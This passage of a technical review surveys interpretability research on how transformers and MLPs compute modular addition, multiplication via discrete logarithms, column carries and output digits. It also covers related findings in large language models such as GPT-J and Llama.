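The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is a weakness of the method because it is zero when the two points are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. No two points are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but modulo 59 the factor can still fall to 0.027. The model has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs.

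Clock logits don't contain this factor. Descriptions of the Clock method differ on where the network multiplies. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which defines both methods, gives input-dependent attention as an example of how a Clock could multiply. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, write that the original work attributed the multiplication to attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, place it in the MLP.

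A network whose attention can vary doesn't have to use it to multiply. In the transformer of Exoo and colleagues, which learns its attention weights, the vector entering the last MLP points in almost exactly the same direction as a sum of one vector for each operand. The last MLP therefore receives an additive code, and it creates the interaction between the operands when it performs the modular addition.

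### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input, but this doesn't explain how the neurons produce it. Yip and colleagues worked that out for a one-layer transformer with constant attention and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 80% of the pairs modulo 59, and it answered all 3,481 pairs correctly.

Almost every neuron has one main frequency, which is the same for its input and its output. For most neurons, this frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance of the input and more than 98% of the variance of the output weights. Each neuron also has a phase φ, which determines the direction on the circle that activates it most. The phase of its output weights is almost exactly 2φ. Among the neurons at frequency 12, a straight line fitted to the input and output phases has an R² above 0.99, and the phases are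 spread roughly evenly around the circle.

Let s = w(a + b)/2 be the direction of the midpoint, up to a half turn. Leaving out the distance factor, a neuron with phase φ has the activation ReLU(cos(s + φ)), and its output weight for the candidate c is cos(wc + 2φ). The logit is the sum of these products over all neurons. With many evenly spread phases, the sum approaches an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

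where φ runs from −π to π. The right side is exactly the cosine that the logits need.

To see why, let u = s + φ. The output weight becomes cos(2u − w(a + b − c)), which equals

cos 2u · cos w(a + b − c) + sin 2u · sin w(a + b − c)

ReLU(cos u) has the same value at u and −u, so the sine part integrates to zero over the whole circle. The cosine part gives cos w(a + b − c) times the integral of cos u cos 2u from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3.

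Without the ReLU, this last integral would run over the whole circle and come to zero, so the result depends on the bend in the activation function. A ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, and the half that remains contains a component at twice the original frequency, which the output weights pick out. Squaring would also produce this component, since cos²u = ½ + ½cos 2u. The method is therefore closely related to using squares to multiply.

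Yip and colleagues compare the neurons to rectangles under a curve. Each rectangle's height is the value of the integrand at the neuron's phase, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width. Five neurons with evenly spaced phases are enough to bring the sum within 11% of the cosine's full height. The trained network has about 128 neurons for each of its four frequencies.

### How closely trained networks follow the formula

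Yip and colleagues first measured the error directly, by comparing the network's sum with the integral for all inputs. The error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

They then proved an upper limit on the error, between 48% and 70%, from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. Any limit below 100% shows that the formula captures something real about the weights. These limits are far above the measured error because the proof adds up the largest possible error of each rectangle, while many of these errors cancel in the network. For this network, the direct measurement is stronger evidence, because 59 is small enough to check every case.

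The researchers also trained 150 more networks from different random starts. Results for all 151 were less tidy:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All neurons have the same main frequency at input and output | 100 of 151 networks |
| Fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons differ | 27 more networks |
| Output phase is twice the input phase at every key frequency (R² above 0.9) | 78 of the 100 |
| Phases are roughly evenly spaced | 54 of the 100 |
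| Measured errors are all below 10% | 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency |

The last three rows cover only the 100 networks that passed the first check. Numerical integration is therefore common in these networks but not universal.

There was also a puzzle in the main network's logits. Although the network has constant attention, the Clock formula fitted its logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. Its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

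−cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c)

When the two points are nearly opposite, cos w(a − b) is close to −1, so this term favours the right answer where the Pizza method is weak.

The correction doesn't need an interaction between a and b. It can also be written as

−½[cos w(2a − c) + cos w(2b − c)]

which is a function of a plus a function of b for each candidate c. A linear readout of the two numbers could supply it. The interaction comes from the main frequency, where the ReLU doubles the angle. This agrees with another test in which Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear half, x/2, and an absolute-value half, |x|/2. When they kept only the contribution of the absolute value, the Pizza formula reached an R² of 0.99 and the Clock formula 0.85.

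Anyone who looked only at this network's logits would have concluded that it was a Clock. For digit products too, a good fit to the output doesn't show which method the network uses.

### A common account of the addition circuits

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock, Pizza and plain MLPs all use the same general strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, remainders for moduli with no common factor together determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

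A frequency that divides the modulus can supply such a remainder. Other frequencies give less exact information, because a neuron is active for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. The groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew roughly in proportion to that logarithm.

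The account was tested on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of a cosine of a and a cosine of b. Replacing the real neurons with these fitted waves left accuracy unchanged in most settings, which is better evidence for the account than the fit alone. In later transformer layers, the fit also had to include waves in a + b, as expected after the first MLP has created an interaction between a and b.

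This account explains which answers each neuron favours and why several frequencies are necessary. By design, it does not explain how the weights produce the result, so Yip and colleagues' integral remains the more detailed explanation of the readout. Something similar may happen in large models, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes six neurons in Llama whose combined output roughly indicates a sum modulo 5.

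### Turning multiplication into addition

Modulo a prime, multiplication is addition with different labels. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Every non-zero number appears once, and its exponent is its discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete logarithm, base 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

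Modulo 7, the discrete logarithms of 4 and 5 to base 3 are also 4 and 5, and they add up to 9. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 9 counts as 3, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 6 when divided by 7. Ordinary logarithms grow with the number, but discrete logarithms rise and fall irregularly and wrap around, which makes them suitable for a circle. If a network places each number at an angle proportional to its discrete logarithm, it can use either the Clock or the Pizza method to multiply.

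*The Discrete-Log Clock* reports this arrangement in a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,544 pairs of non-zero numbers. It had memorised these by about epoch 500 but began to solve new pairs only between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. It eventually solved all of them correctly.

The paper compares the network's Fourier features with the numbers in their usual order and in the order of their discrete logarithms:

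| Measure | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies, at least five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few dominate. The relabelling turns what looks like noise in the usual order into a small set of waves.

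The same pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For 113, it appeared with about 80% of random seeds. The paper gives this figure in one sentence of its conclusion and doesn't describe the other networks.

The spectra are strong evidence about how the network represents numbers, but the evidence about how it multiplies is weaker, because the paper derives the MLP's computation from the trigonometric formulas and doesn't test it by changing the network. The heatmaps of neuron activity show diagonal stripes when both operands are in logarithm order, which suggests that activity depends on the sum of the two logarithms. But the activity of a neuron that reads the midpoint of two points would also depend on their difference, and its heatmap would show separate patches along each diagonal. Unbroken stripes would mean that the neuron's input already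 contains an interaction, which attention would have to create. Yip and colleagues' regression and a check of the neurons' inputs could help decide between the two methods.

If the network relies on the four key frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, removing frequency 47 should make it confuse 7 × 8 = 56 with 57. A number and its negative, such as 56 and 113 − 56 = 57, have logarithms that always differ by 56. They therefore have identical features at the even frequencies 2, 8 and 56, and only frequency 47 distinguishes them.

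### Earlier evidence for discrete logarithms

*The Discrete-Log Clock* contrasts its result with those of two 2024 papers that, by its account, found multiplication to require all frequencies. This is correct for Furuta and colleagues, whose one-layer transformers for multiplication modulo 97 had all frequencies about equally strong and cosines stronger than sines. They used the usual order of the numbers, in which a wave in the discrete logarithm has no clear period.

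The discrete logarithm may also explain the cosines. A wave in the logarithm with an even frequency has the same value at a and p − a, so it consists only of cosines when the numbers are put back in their usual order. If most of the network's key frequencies were even, as three of the four are for p = 113, its embedding would be biased toward cosines.

Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, had in fact already used the discrete logarithm. They wrote down exact weights for an MLP whose neurons square their inputs. If A and B are the logarithms of the operands, a neuron squares the sum cos(wA + φ) + cos(wB + ψ), and the interaction in the result is

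2 cos(wA + φ) cos(wB + ψ) = cos(w(A + B) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(A − B) + φ − ψ)

The output weights have the phase φ + ψ, so the terms in A + B reinforce each other across neurons. The phases of all other terms don't match, so those terms average out. A separate neuron handles zero. Doshi and colleagues then trained an MLP with 500 such neurons on half of the pairs modulo 97, and its weights were also periodic when the numbers were put in logarithm order.

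Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found the same kind of hidden order modulo 61 in small neural networks and in kernel machines, a different type of learning algorithm. To test whether the order helps, they transformed the inputs before training with a random matrix in which each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place. For multiplication, they arranged the matrix by discrete logarithm. With 17.5% of all pairs as training data, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy on new pairs within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs hadn't done so after 3,000. Building the logarithm's order into the inputs therefore makes multiplication much easier to learn, although this doesn't prove that a network with ordinary inputs finds the same solution.

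Furuta and colleagues provide indirect evidence from transformers. They took a transformer that had learned addition, froze everything except the embedding and unembedding, and trained those two parts on multiplication. With little training data, the new network learned faster than one trained from scratch. Transfer from multiplication to addition worked too. This is expected if the two tasks differ mainly in their labels. Frozen embeddings, though, didn't transfer between addition and multiplication. The test isn't very reliable, because a frozen subtraction network couldn't even relearn subtraction.

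Doshi and colleagues suggest a general rule for which modular tasks networks learn well. They expect success if the answer has the form

h(g_1(a) + g_2(b))

The form h(g_1(a) + g_2(b)) describes an additive code followed by a readout h. Multiplication fits this form if g_1 and g_2 are discrete logarithms and h reverses them. The researchers' experiments support the rule, but they have not proved it. Furuta and colleagues found a similar contrast modulo 97, where networks learned (a + b)² from 30% of the pairs but needed 80% for a² + ab + b².

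A column of long multiplication is closer to the difficult case, since a_1 b_0 + a_0 b_1 adds two products of different digits. Doshi and colleagues built a network by hand for polynomials with several terms. One part computes each term, a softmax makes each result nearly certain, and another part adds the results. Bai and colleagues' network has been proposed to follow the same order, with products in the first layer and sums in the second, but a column total requires ordinary sums instead of remainders.

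### When the modulus is not prime

A number can have a discrete logarithm only if multiplication by it can be undone. Modulo 15, multiplication by 3 cannot be undone, because 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12. So 3 has no inverse, and no logarithm for it would be consistent with those of 4 and 14.

Chen and colleagues propose that a network can handle such cases by sorting numbers into classes according to their greatest common divisor with the modulus. If no prime divides the modulus twice, each class contains a number that acts as 1, and every member has an inverse in the class. Modulo 15, one class is {3, 6, 9, 12}, where 6 acts as 1 because multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged. The inverse of 12 is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36, which has remainder 6 when divided by 15.

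Under this proposal, a network first determines the class of the product and then uses Fourier features within that class to find the exact answer. For 4 × 3 modulo 15, the class is {3, 6, 9, 12}, and its identity element is 6. The readout scores the candidate 12 by checking whether 4 × 3 multiplied by the inverse of 12 gives 6. The inverse of 12 in this class is 3, and 12 × 3 = 36, which equals 6 modulo 15.

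Multiplication modulo 165 has eight classes. In Chen and colleagues' transformer for this task, one attention head had weights that varied in blocks matching the classes, and the weights of the other three heads had finer, periodic patterns. The researchers suggest that the first head selects the class and the others help to identify the number within it. But a network without attention, which received the two embeddings side by side, learned the task faster and just as well, so attention is not necessary for selecting the class.

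Chen and colleagues also predicted the logits from the Fourier features of each class. The predictions explained between 71.2% of the variance, for the 80 numbers that have ordinary inverses, and 99.4%, for a class with only two members, where there is little to explain. They call their evidence "only correlational" and leave a full account of the MLP to future work, so their proposal explains how the network represents a product more clearly than how it computes one.

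### The last digit in base 10

The last digit of a product is the product modulo 10, and 10 has no repeated prime factor. Grouping the digits by their greatest common divisor with 10 gives four classes: {1, 3, 7, 9}, {2, 4, 6, 8}, {5} and {0}. In the even class, 6 acts as 1 does in ordinary multiplication, because multiplying 2, 4, 6 or 8 by 6 leaves the last digit unchanged.

The two large classes both follow the discrete logarithm modulo 5. With base 2, the powers are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then repeat. A digit such as 7 leaves 2 when divided by 5, so its logarithm is 1:

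| Logarithm modulo 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd digit | 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Even digit | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

For 7 × 8, the logarithms are 1 and 3. Their sum is 4, which wraps to 0, so the last digit is 1 or 6. Since 8 is even, the product is even and the last digit is 6. For 3 × 9, the logarithms 3 and 2 add up to 5, which wraps to 1, so the last digit is 2 or 7. Both factors are odd, so it is 7. If one factor is 5 and neither is 0, the last digit is 5 when both are odd and 0 otherwise.

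A transformer could do this with the methods above. It would place the logarithms at quarter turns on a circle, with 7 at one quarter turn and 8 at three quarters. Parity needs a separate non-linear step, because a product is odd only if both digits are. One ReLU neuron that is active only when both digits are odd is enough.

With equal attention weights, one circle isn't enough. The digits 1 and 4 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 3, so both pairs average to the centre, even though 1 × 4 ends in 4 and 2 × 3 ends in 6. The digits' parity doesn't separate the pairs either, because each has one odd and one even digit. A second feature at twice the frequency separates them because it distinguishes even logarithms from odd ones. The networks of Yip and colleagues use a doubled frequency to correct the same weakness.

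### Why this does not settle ordinary multiplication

This method finds the 6 in 56 but not the 5. The products 2 × 3, 2 × 8, 4 × 9 and 7 × 8 all end in 6, but their tens digits are 0, 1, 3 and 5. The tens digit depends on the size of the product, which remainders don't preserve. A network could get the tens digit from ordinary logarithms and the units digit from discrete ones, but it would need to encode each input digit in two ways.

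Longer multiplication problems require the tens digits of the single-digit products. In column 1 of 38 × 47, the last digits of 32 and 21 and the incoming carry of 5 add up to 8, which is the correct output digit. But the carry into the next column depends on the full total of 58, so a network that represented only the last digits of the products could not compute it.

Digit multiplication also puts less pressure on a network to learn a rule. The networks that multiply modulo 113 and 165 trained on only 30% of a table with thousands of entries and had to predict the rest. There are only 100 pairs of digits, and each occurs many times in the training data of a four-digit model, so a lookup table would do just as well as a rule.

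The studies of digit multiplication discussed so far do not report discrete logarithms. In Satariyan and colleagues' embeddings, the digits form a circle in numerical order, whereas a discrete logarithm would put the odd digits in the order 1, 7, 9, 3. Other components of the embeddings could still contain that order.

Spectra would be poor evidence for it in base 10. A class of four digits has only two frequencies besides the constant, so almost any code for those digits would look sparse. Chen and colleagues left their four-member class out of this part of their analysis for the same reason. Ordinary Fourier features with period 5 would also be poor evidence, because every function of the remainder modulo 5, including the waves in the discrete logarithm, is a weighted sum of those features and a constant.

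An intervention could be more informative. Suppose researchers found a logarithm circle in the code for 7 and 8 at a cache site. They could rotate 7's contribution forward by an eighth of a turn and 8's back by the same amount. Neither point would then match any digit, but the sum of the angles would be unchanged. A readout that adds angles should still produce a 6, while a lookup table would receive two inputs that were absent from its training.

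## From a column total to an output digit

Once a network has the total for a column, it still has to compute the output digit. This is the remainder after division by 10, c_k = ĉ_k mod 10, so the 58 in column 1 of 38 × 47 becomes an 8. The step is non-linear because the digit repeatedly rises from 0 to 9 and drops back to 0 as the total grows. In column 3 of a four-digit problem, the total can reach 350, so this drop can occur as many as 35 times.

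### How accurate the total must be

If the network stores the total as a single number, the error has to stay below 0.5, or the total will round to a different whole number with a different last digit. For operands with random digits, the total in column 3 averages about 87, with a standard deviation of 43. A linear readout with an R² of 0.999 would still have a typical error of about 1.4. If the errors are normally distributed, it would round to the right total less than a third of the time. So a probe for ĉ_3 has to fit almost perfectly to show that the last MLP could read the total as one number.

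A circular code requires less precision. Ten digits on a circle are 36° apart, so an angle only has to be accurate to within 18°, a twentieth of a turn. But attention can't add up the angles of several digit products, because adding the sines of angles doesn't generally give the sine of their sum.

### A staircase of ReLU neurons

One MLP layer can turn the total x into its last digit by subtracting 10 at every multiple of 10:

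x mod 10 = x − 10·Σ_(j=1 to 35) [ReLU(x − 10j + 1) − ReLU(x − 10j)]

For whole numbers, each bracket is 0 when x is below 10j and 1 otherwise. For 58, the first five brackets are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives 58 − 50 = 8. There are 35 brackets with two neurons each, so 70 neurons are enough. The unembedding can then choose the digit with linear logits. If the MLP's output is d, the logit 2dc − c² is largest for the digit c closest to d.

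The last of the 70 neurons never fires, because x never exceeds 350. A single layer of ReLU neurons that read only x needs at least 69 of them to be right for every whole number from 0 to 350. The logit for 0 minus the logit for 5 must be positive at 0, negative at 5, positive at 10, and so on up to 350. A piecewise linear function needs at least 69 bends to do this, and each neuron adds at most one. This holds however the output codes the digits. A trained network could still leave out the highest steps and get few answers wrong, since such large totals are rare.

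The formula above works for exact totals but tolerates very little noise. An estimate of 59.1 gives 8.1 instead of 9, because the drop to 0 at 60 starts at 59. The network can make the drops steeper, so that each runs from 0.6 to 0.4 below a multiple of 10. It then tolerates errors of up to 0.4, but the output weights have to grow from 10 to 50.

One of several ways to shorten the staircase is for the first MLP to write the last digit of each product as well as the product itself. The second layer can then add up the last digits. In column 3, their sum is at most 36 and the incoming carry is at most 26. The total stays below 70, so six steps and 12 neurons are enough.

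A deeper network could also subtract 320 if the total is at least that large, then do the same with 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10. This also takes 12 neurons, but spread over six successive layers. *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (2022), a paper on networks that process graphs, relies on a general construction of this kind, whose size and depth grow only with the logarithm of the number of multiples. The two-layer network of Bai and colleagues can't use it, because only one MLP comes after the attention heads that collect the column.

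The problem almost disappears with a sine activation function. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two sine neurons can find the remainder of a sum with any number of terms, while the width of a ReLU network has to grow in proportion to that number. For a column total x, the two neurons would compute the sine and cosine of 36° times x. When x is 58, the angle is five full turns plus 288°, which is the position of the digit 8.

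The staircase can also help us recognise how a trained network takes the remainder. A neuron that receives the total as one number can switch on at some threshold, but it can't switch on only at 7, 17 and 27. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in a language model that track each of the ten possible last digits of a sum. Their input must already repeat every ten. Plotting the activity of every neuron in the last MLP against ĉ_3 would show which kind of neuron a multiplication network has.

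### The single step in addition

When two numbers are added, a column total is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the staircase has one step. Small addition models seem to contain this staircase. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers and then removed the last MLP. Digits that needed no incoming carry stayed correct in 89% to 99% of cases. Digits that needed one were too low by exactly 1 in 86% to 100% of cases. The last MLP therefore adds the carry to a digit sum that earlier parts have prepared. In one network, Kruthoff had to remove about 86 neurons to stop the carrying completely, so the network used far more neurons for carrying than a hand-made solution needs.

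Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small models and tested four of them in depth. In these models, one sub-task is to add two digits modulo 10, and another is to work out the carry, which may have to pass through a long run of nines. A later component at the answer position combines the two results. When the researchers gradually moved this component's input from one carry value to the other, its output changed in a step. This is direct evidence for a threshold, but only for a carry of 0 or 1, whereas the carry in column 3 of a multiplication can take any value from 0 to 26.

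### The pentagonal prism

Bai and colleagues report a striking geometry in the state that their network reaches after the last MLP. They took the vectors at the position that predicts c_2 and plotted the three directions in which these vary most. The ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism. The first direction separates even digits from odd ones, and the other two place each group on a pentagon:

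| Angle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even digit | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Odd digit | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The angle gives the remainder after division by 5, and together with parity this determines the digit. The arrangement suits addition modulo 10, since adding 1 to a digit switches the pentagon and turns the angle by 72°. In column 1 of 38 × 47, the network has to add a carry of 5 to a column sum of 53. The last digit of 53 and the carry are both odd, so the result is even. Their angles of 216° and 0° add up to 216°, and the even digit at that angle is 8.

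To measure the pattern, the researchers fitted six Fourier terms to lists of ten entries, one for each digit. The terms are a constant, a sine and cosine with period 10, a sine and cosine with period 5, and parity. The constant only fits the average, which doesn't count toward R². The other five terms cover five of the remaining nine dimensions, so a list of random entries has an expected R² of 5/9, or 0.56. The last column below shows what fraction of the gap between this baseline and a perfect fit each result closes.

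| Fitted object | Median R² | Share of the gap above random entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit embeddings | 0.84 | 64% |
| Output weights of the last MLP | 0.95 | 89% |
| Final state | 0.99 | 98% |

Random entries are a lenient baseline. The plain list 0, 1, 2, …, 9 also reaches an R² of 0.84 with these six terms, so the embeddings fit no better than a straight number line. Fitting only parity and the period-5 pair, the terms that make up the prism, would be a sharper test. The number line would then have an R² of 0.21, and random entries would average 0.33.

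The two higher scores, 0.95 and 0.99, also need a different baseline. Before fitting, Bai and colleagues multiplied the MLP weights and final states by the matrix of digit embeddings, which turns each vector into ten numbers, one per digit. Each list of ten is a weighted sum of the embeddings' coordinates, so it can inherit their pattern across the digits. Passing random vectors through the same matrix would show how much of the two scores comes from this projection.

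A good fit also does not mean that the scores favour the right digit, because the researchers chose the coefficients separately for each problem. A final state that pointed to a 3 instead of an 8 could fit equally well. The evidence that the states are sorted by digit comes from the plot.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that number embeddings can have a strong periodic signal without letting a linear classifier read the last digit. They trained several architectures on the same ten billion tokens of text and examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. The embeddings from an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than those from a transformer. Yet a linear classifier could read the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings no better than chance, while its accuracy on the transformer's embeddings was 85% of the way from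 chance to perfect. Even the counts of each number in the text had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

Their experiments with addition suggest that the prism's periods come from the base in which the model writes its answers. Models trained to add six-digit numbers in base 10 developed embeddings from which a linear classifier could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, it could do the same for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which has no two coprime factors greater than 1, the classifiers stayed at chance. A multiplication network that writes base-10 digits could acquire periods 2 and 5 for the same reason, however it multiplies.

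The prism isn't necessary for a correct digit either. Bai and colleagues' ordinary network also learned c_2, yet its final states at that position show no obvious pattern. The final state comes after the last MLP, so it represents the finished answer. A staircase, a lookup table and a rotation could all produce a prism. To find out how the network takes the remainder, researchers have to examine the vector before the network has computed the digit.

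### A ring for the carry

Satariyan and colleagues followed this vector through six layers. They trained models with 4.8 million non-embedding parameters on a million four-digit problems, giving extra weight to problems with many carries. Accuracy depended heavily on spacing. With a space between all digits, three models got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers right, while a single run without spaces got 1%.

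The spaces may help because each one gives the model a separate position for predicting the next digit. Without a space, the same vector has to represent the digit just written and be used to predict the next one. The spaces also provide extra positions for computation and change how the columns line up, and the researchers haven't tested these explanations against each other. The 1% figure is uncertain because it comes from one run, but it is consistent with the failure of Bai and colleagues' ordinary network, which also had no spaces.

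The most interesting vector is at the space just before the column-3 digit. After the fourth layer, a two-dimensional plot of this vector for many problems shows a ring of points ordered by the incoming carry. After the sixth and last layer, the points instead form clusters by output digit. For this column, the change from a carry to a digit therefore seems to happen in the last two layers.

The ring shape may be an artefact of the plotting method. Satariyan and colleagues used a diffusion map, which places points close together if short steps through the data connect them. *Study of the Diffusion Map method in the context of social science* (2025) shows that such maps turn simple open curves into parabolas. According to *Manifold learning* (2023), a horseshoe in such a plot may be an artefact, and *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses the same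 effect mathematically for a related method. A carry that simply increases along a bent line could therefore look like part of a ring. Problems without carries form only short arcs, while problems with seven carries form nearly closed rings, which Satariyan and colleagues attribute to the number of different carry values in each group. If the ring is real, the vectors for the lowest and highest carries should also be close together in the full residual stream.

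The order of the points doesn't prove that the vector holds the carry, either. With random digits, the incoming carry and the column 3 total correlate at about 0.76, so points sorted by total would also look roughly sorted by carry.

### What matched patching can separate

In the matched patching described earlier, donors with a carry of 5 instead of 10 switched the digit in up to 84% of cases, so the model uses this vector. Satariyan and colleagues found a donor with exactly the same column sum for 90% to 96% of problems, depending on the column.

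Because the donor has the same column sum, the result can't show whether the vector holds the carry, the total or the finished digit. A donor with a different column sum would distinguish the carry from the total and the digit, but it wouldn't distinguish the total from the digit.

In one experiment without matching, the researchers patched in the average vector of all problems with the donor's carry. In column 4 this gave the expected digit in only about 10% of cases, compared with 85% to 95% for matched donors. But they patched every layer, including the last, where the vector alone determines the digit, so an average over many different digits has to fail there. Repeating the experiment without patching the last layer would be informative, because averaging over many column sums blurs the total and the digit but leaves the carry intact.

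A further test varied the difference between the two carries and left the last layer unpatched. In column 3, the digit shifted by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases. The shift is measured from the digit the model wrote before patching, so mistakes in the original answer don't lower the score. The vector therefore differs across many carry values, not just 5 and 10. The donors were again matched, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the carry from that of the total.

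Other columns behave differently. No digit product falls in column 7, so its digit is the incoming carry, with no remainder to take. From the second layer on, patching that column's position changed the digit every time. In column 4, patching the column's position had no effect up to the fourth layer. Until then, the useful information was at the position that predicts the column-5 digit, where patching changed the column-4 digit in 36% to 39% of cases. These models write the highest digit first, so that position comes earlier, and computing the column-5 digit also requires the carry into column 4. The model seems to work out the carry there and pass it to the column-4 position. Satariyan and colleagues didn't identify the attention heads that do this.

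If the column-3 vector holds only the carry after the fifth layer, the last layer has to fetch the column sum, add the carry and take the remainder. If the vector already holds the total, the last layer only has to take the remainder. The published experiments don't show which of these happens or what the neurons of the last layer compute.

### Extracting a digit in other bases

Darade and Thorat's models perform a similar step when they output the lowest digit of a number N in base B, which is N mod B. In base 10 they only have to copy a digit from the prompt, but in other bases they have to compute it. Their ten-layer models got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data.

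To find out where the models combine their inputs, the researchers searched for the attention connections that the models need. About a fifth of the candidate connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy. In this reduced network, the number, the base and the requested position reach the output positions along mostly separate routes. Linear probes also recovered the final digit most accurately from the output positions in the last layers. Both results suggest that the models combine the inputs late, at the output positions.

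The models of Darade and Thorat don't seem to pass a quotient to the output positions, and a multiplication network might likewise produce the 8 of 58 without first computing the carry of 5 and subtracting 50. How their models form the digit at the output positions is unknown, so the study doesn't explain how a multiplication network would get from the total to the digit.

A language model can get the total right and still get the remainder wrong. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding to get 14, then converting that to February. The researchers also took internal vectors from month questions the model had got wrong and patched them into ordinary addition problems. In 63% of cases, the model then wrote the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. So for many of the wrong answers, the model had added correctly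 but converted the sum to the wrong month. The paper analyses the addition down to individual neurons but leaves the conversion for future work.

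## Evidence from large language models

Unlike the small networks in the earlier sections, which learned little besides arithmetic, large language models learn arithmetic from general text. Many of them represent a multi-digit number as one token. Llama 3, for example, has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so it can answer both 7 × 8 and 23 × 37 with a single prediction. Most detailed studies of such single-token predictions concern addition, and their findings may not apply to multiplication.

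### Where the operands meet

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) looked for the parts of GPT-J (six billion parameters) that matter most for arithmetic. The researchers patched the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time from one problem into another and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the first problem's answer. At the last token of the question, attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects.

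A swap like this changes both the operands and the answer, so Stolfo and colleagues repeated it with pairs of problems that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The MLPs at layers 19 and 20 lost most of their effect, while attention kept its effect. So attention seems to carry the operands to the last token, and these MLPs seem to produce the answer. The main results combine all four operations, so they don't show whether multiplication happens in the same layers as addition.

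*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) traces the operands through Llama3-8B. Whatever the numbers are, one attention head in layer 16 attends to the first operand, one in layer 15 to the second, and one in layer 2 to the operator. Blocking all earlier attention to those tokens made no difference, so each head carries information only about the token it attends to. Together the two operand heads write an additive code. Each operand passes through its own head's matrices, which makes the two easier to tell apart than in the output of a single head. Because the code is additive, the interaction between the operands must come from elsewhere, most likely the MLPs.

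These three heads matter for all four operations, but multiplication needs many more. The researchers replaced every component outside a chosen set with its average and measured "faithfulness". Faithfulness is 1 if the right answer's logit is as high, relative to the largest logit, as in the intact model. Six heads gave a faithfulness of 0.97 for addition. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90, and five of them are in layers 17 to 22, later than any of the heads for addition. One round of attention followed by MLPs therefore describes addition better than multiplication. A faithfulness of 0.90 doesn't mean 90% accuracy, because a right answer that narrowly loses to a wrong one still scores highly.

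According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) also found a small set of attention connections that brings the operands to the last token. This set worked for direct arithmetic questions but failed on word problems and code.

Linear probes show roughly at which layer the answer becomes readable. Nikankin and colleagues could read it at the last token starting at layer 16 of Llama3-8B. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* found that accuracy first exceeded 50% at layer 19, whether the problem was written in symbols, Python code or words.

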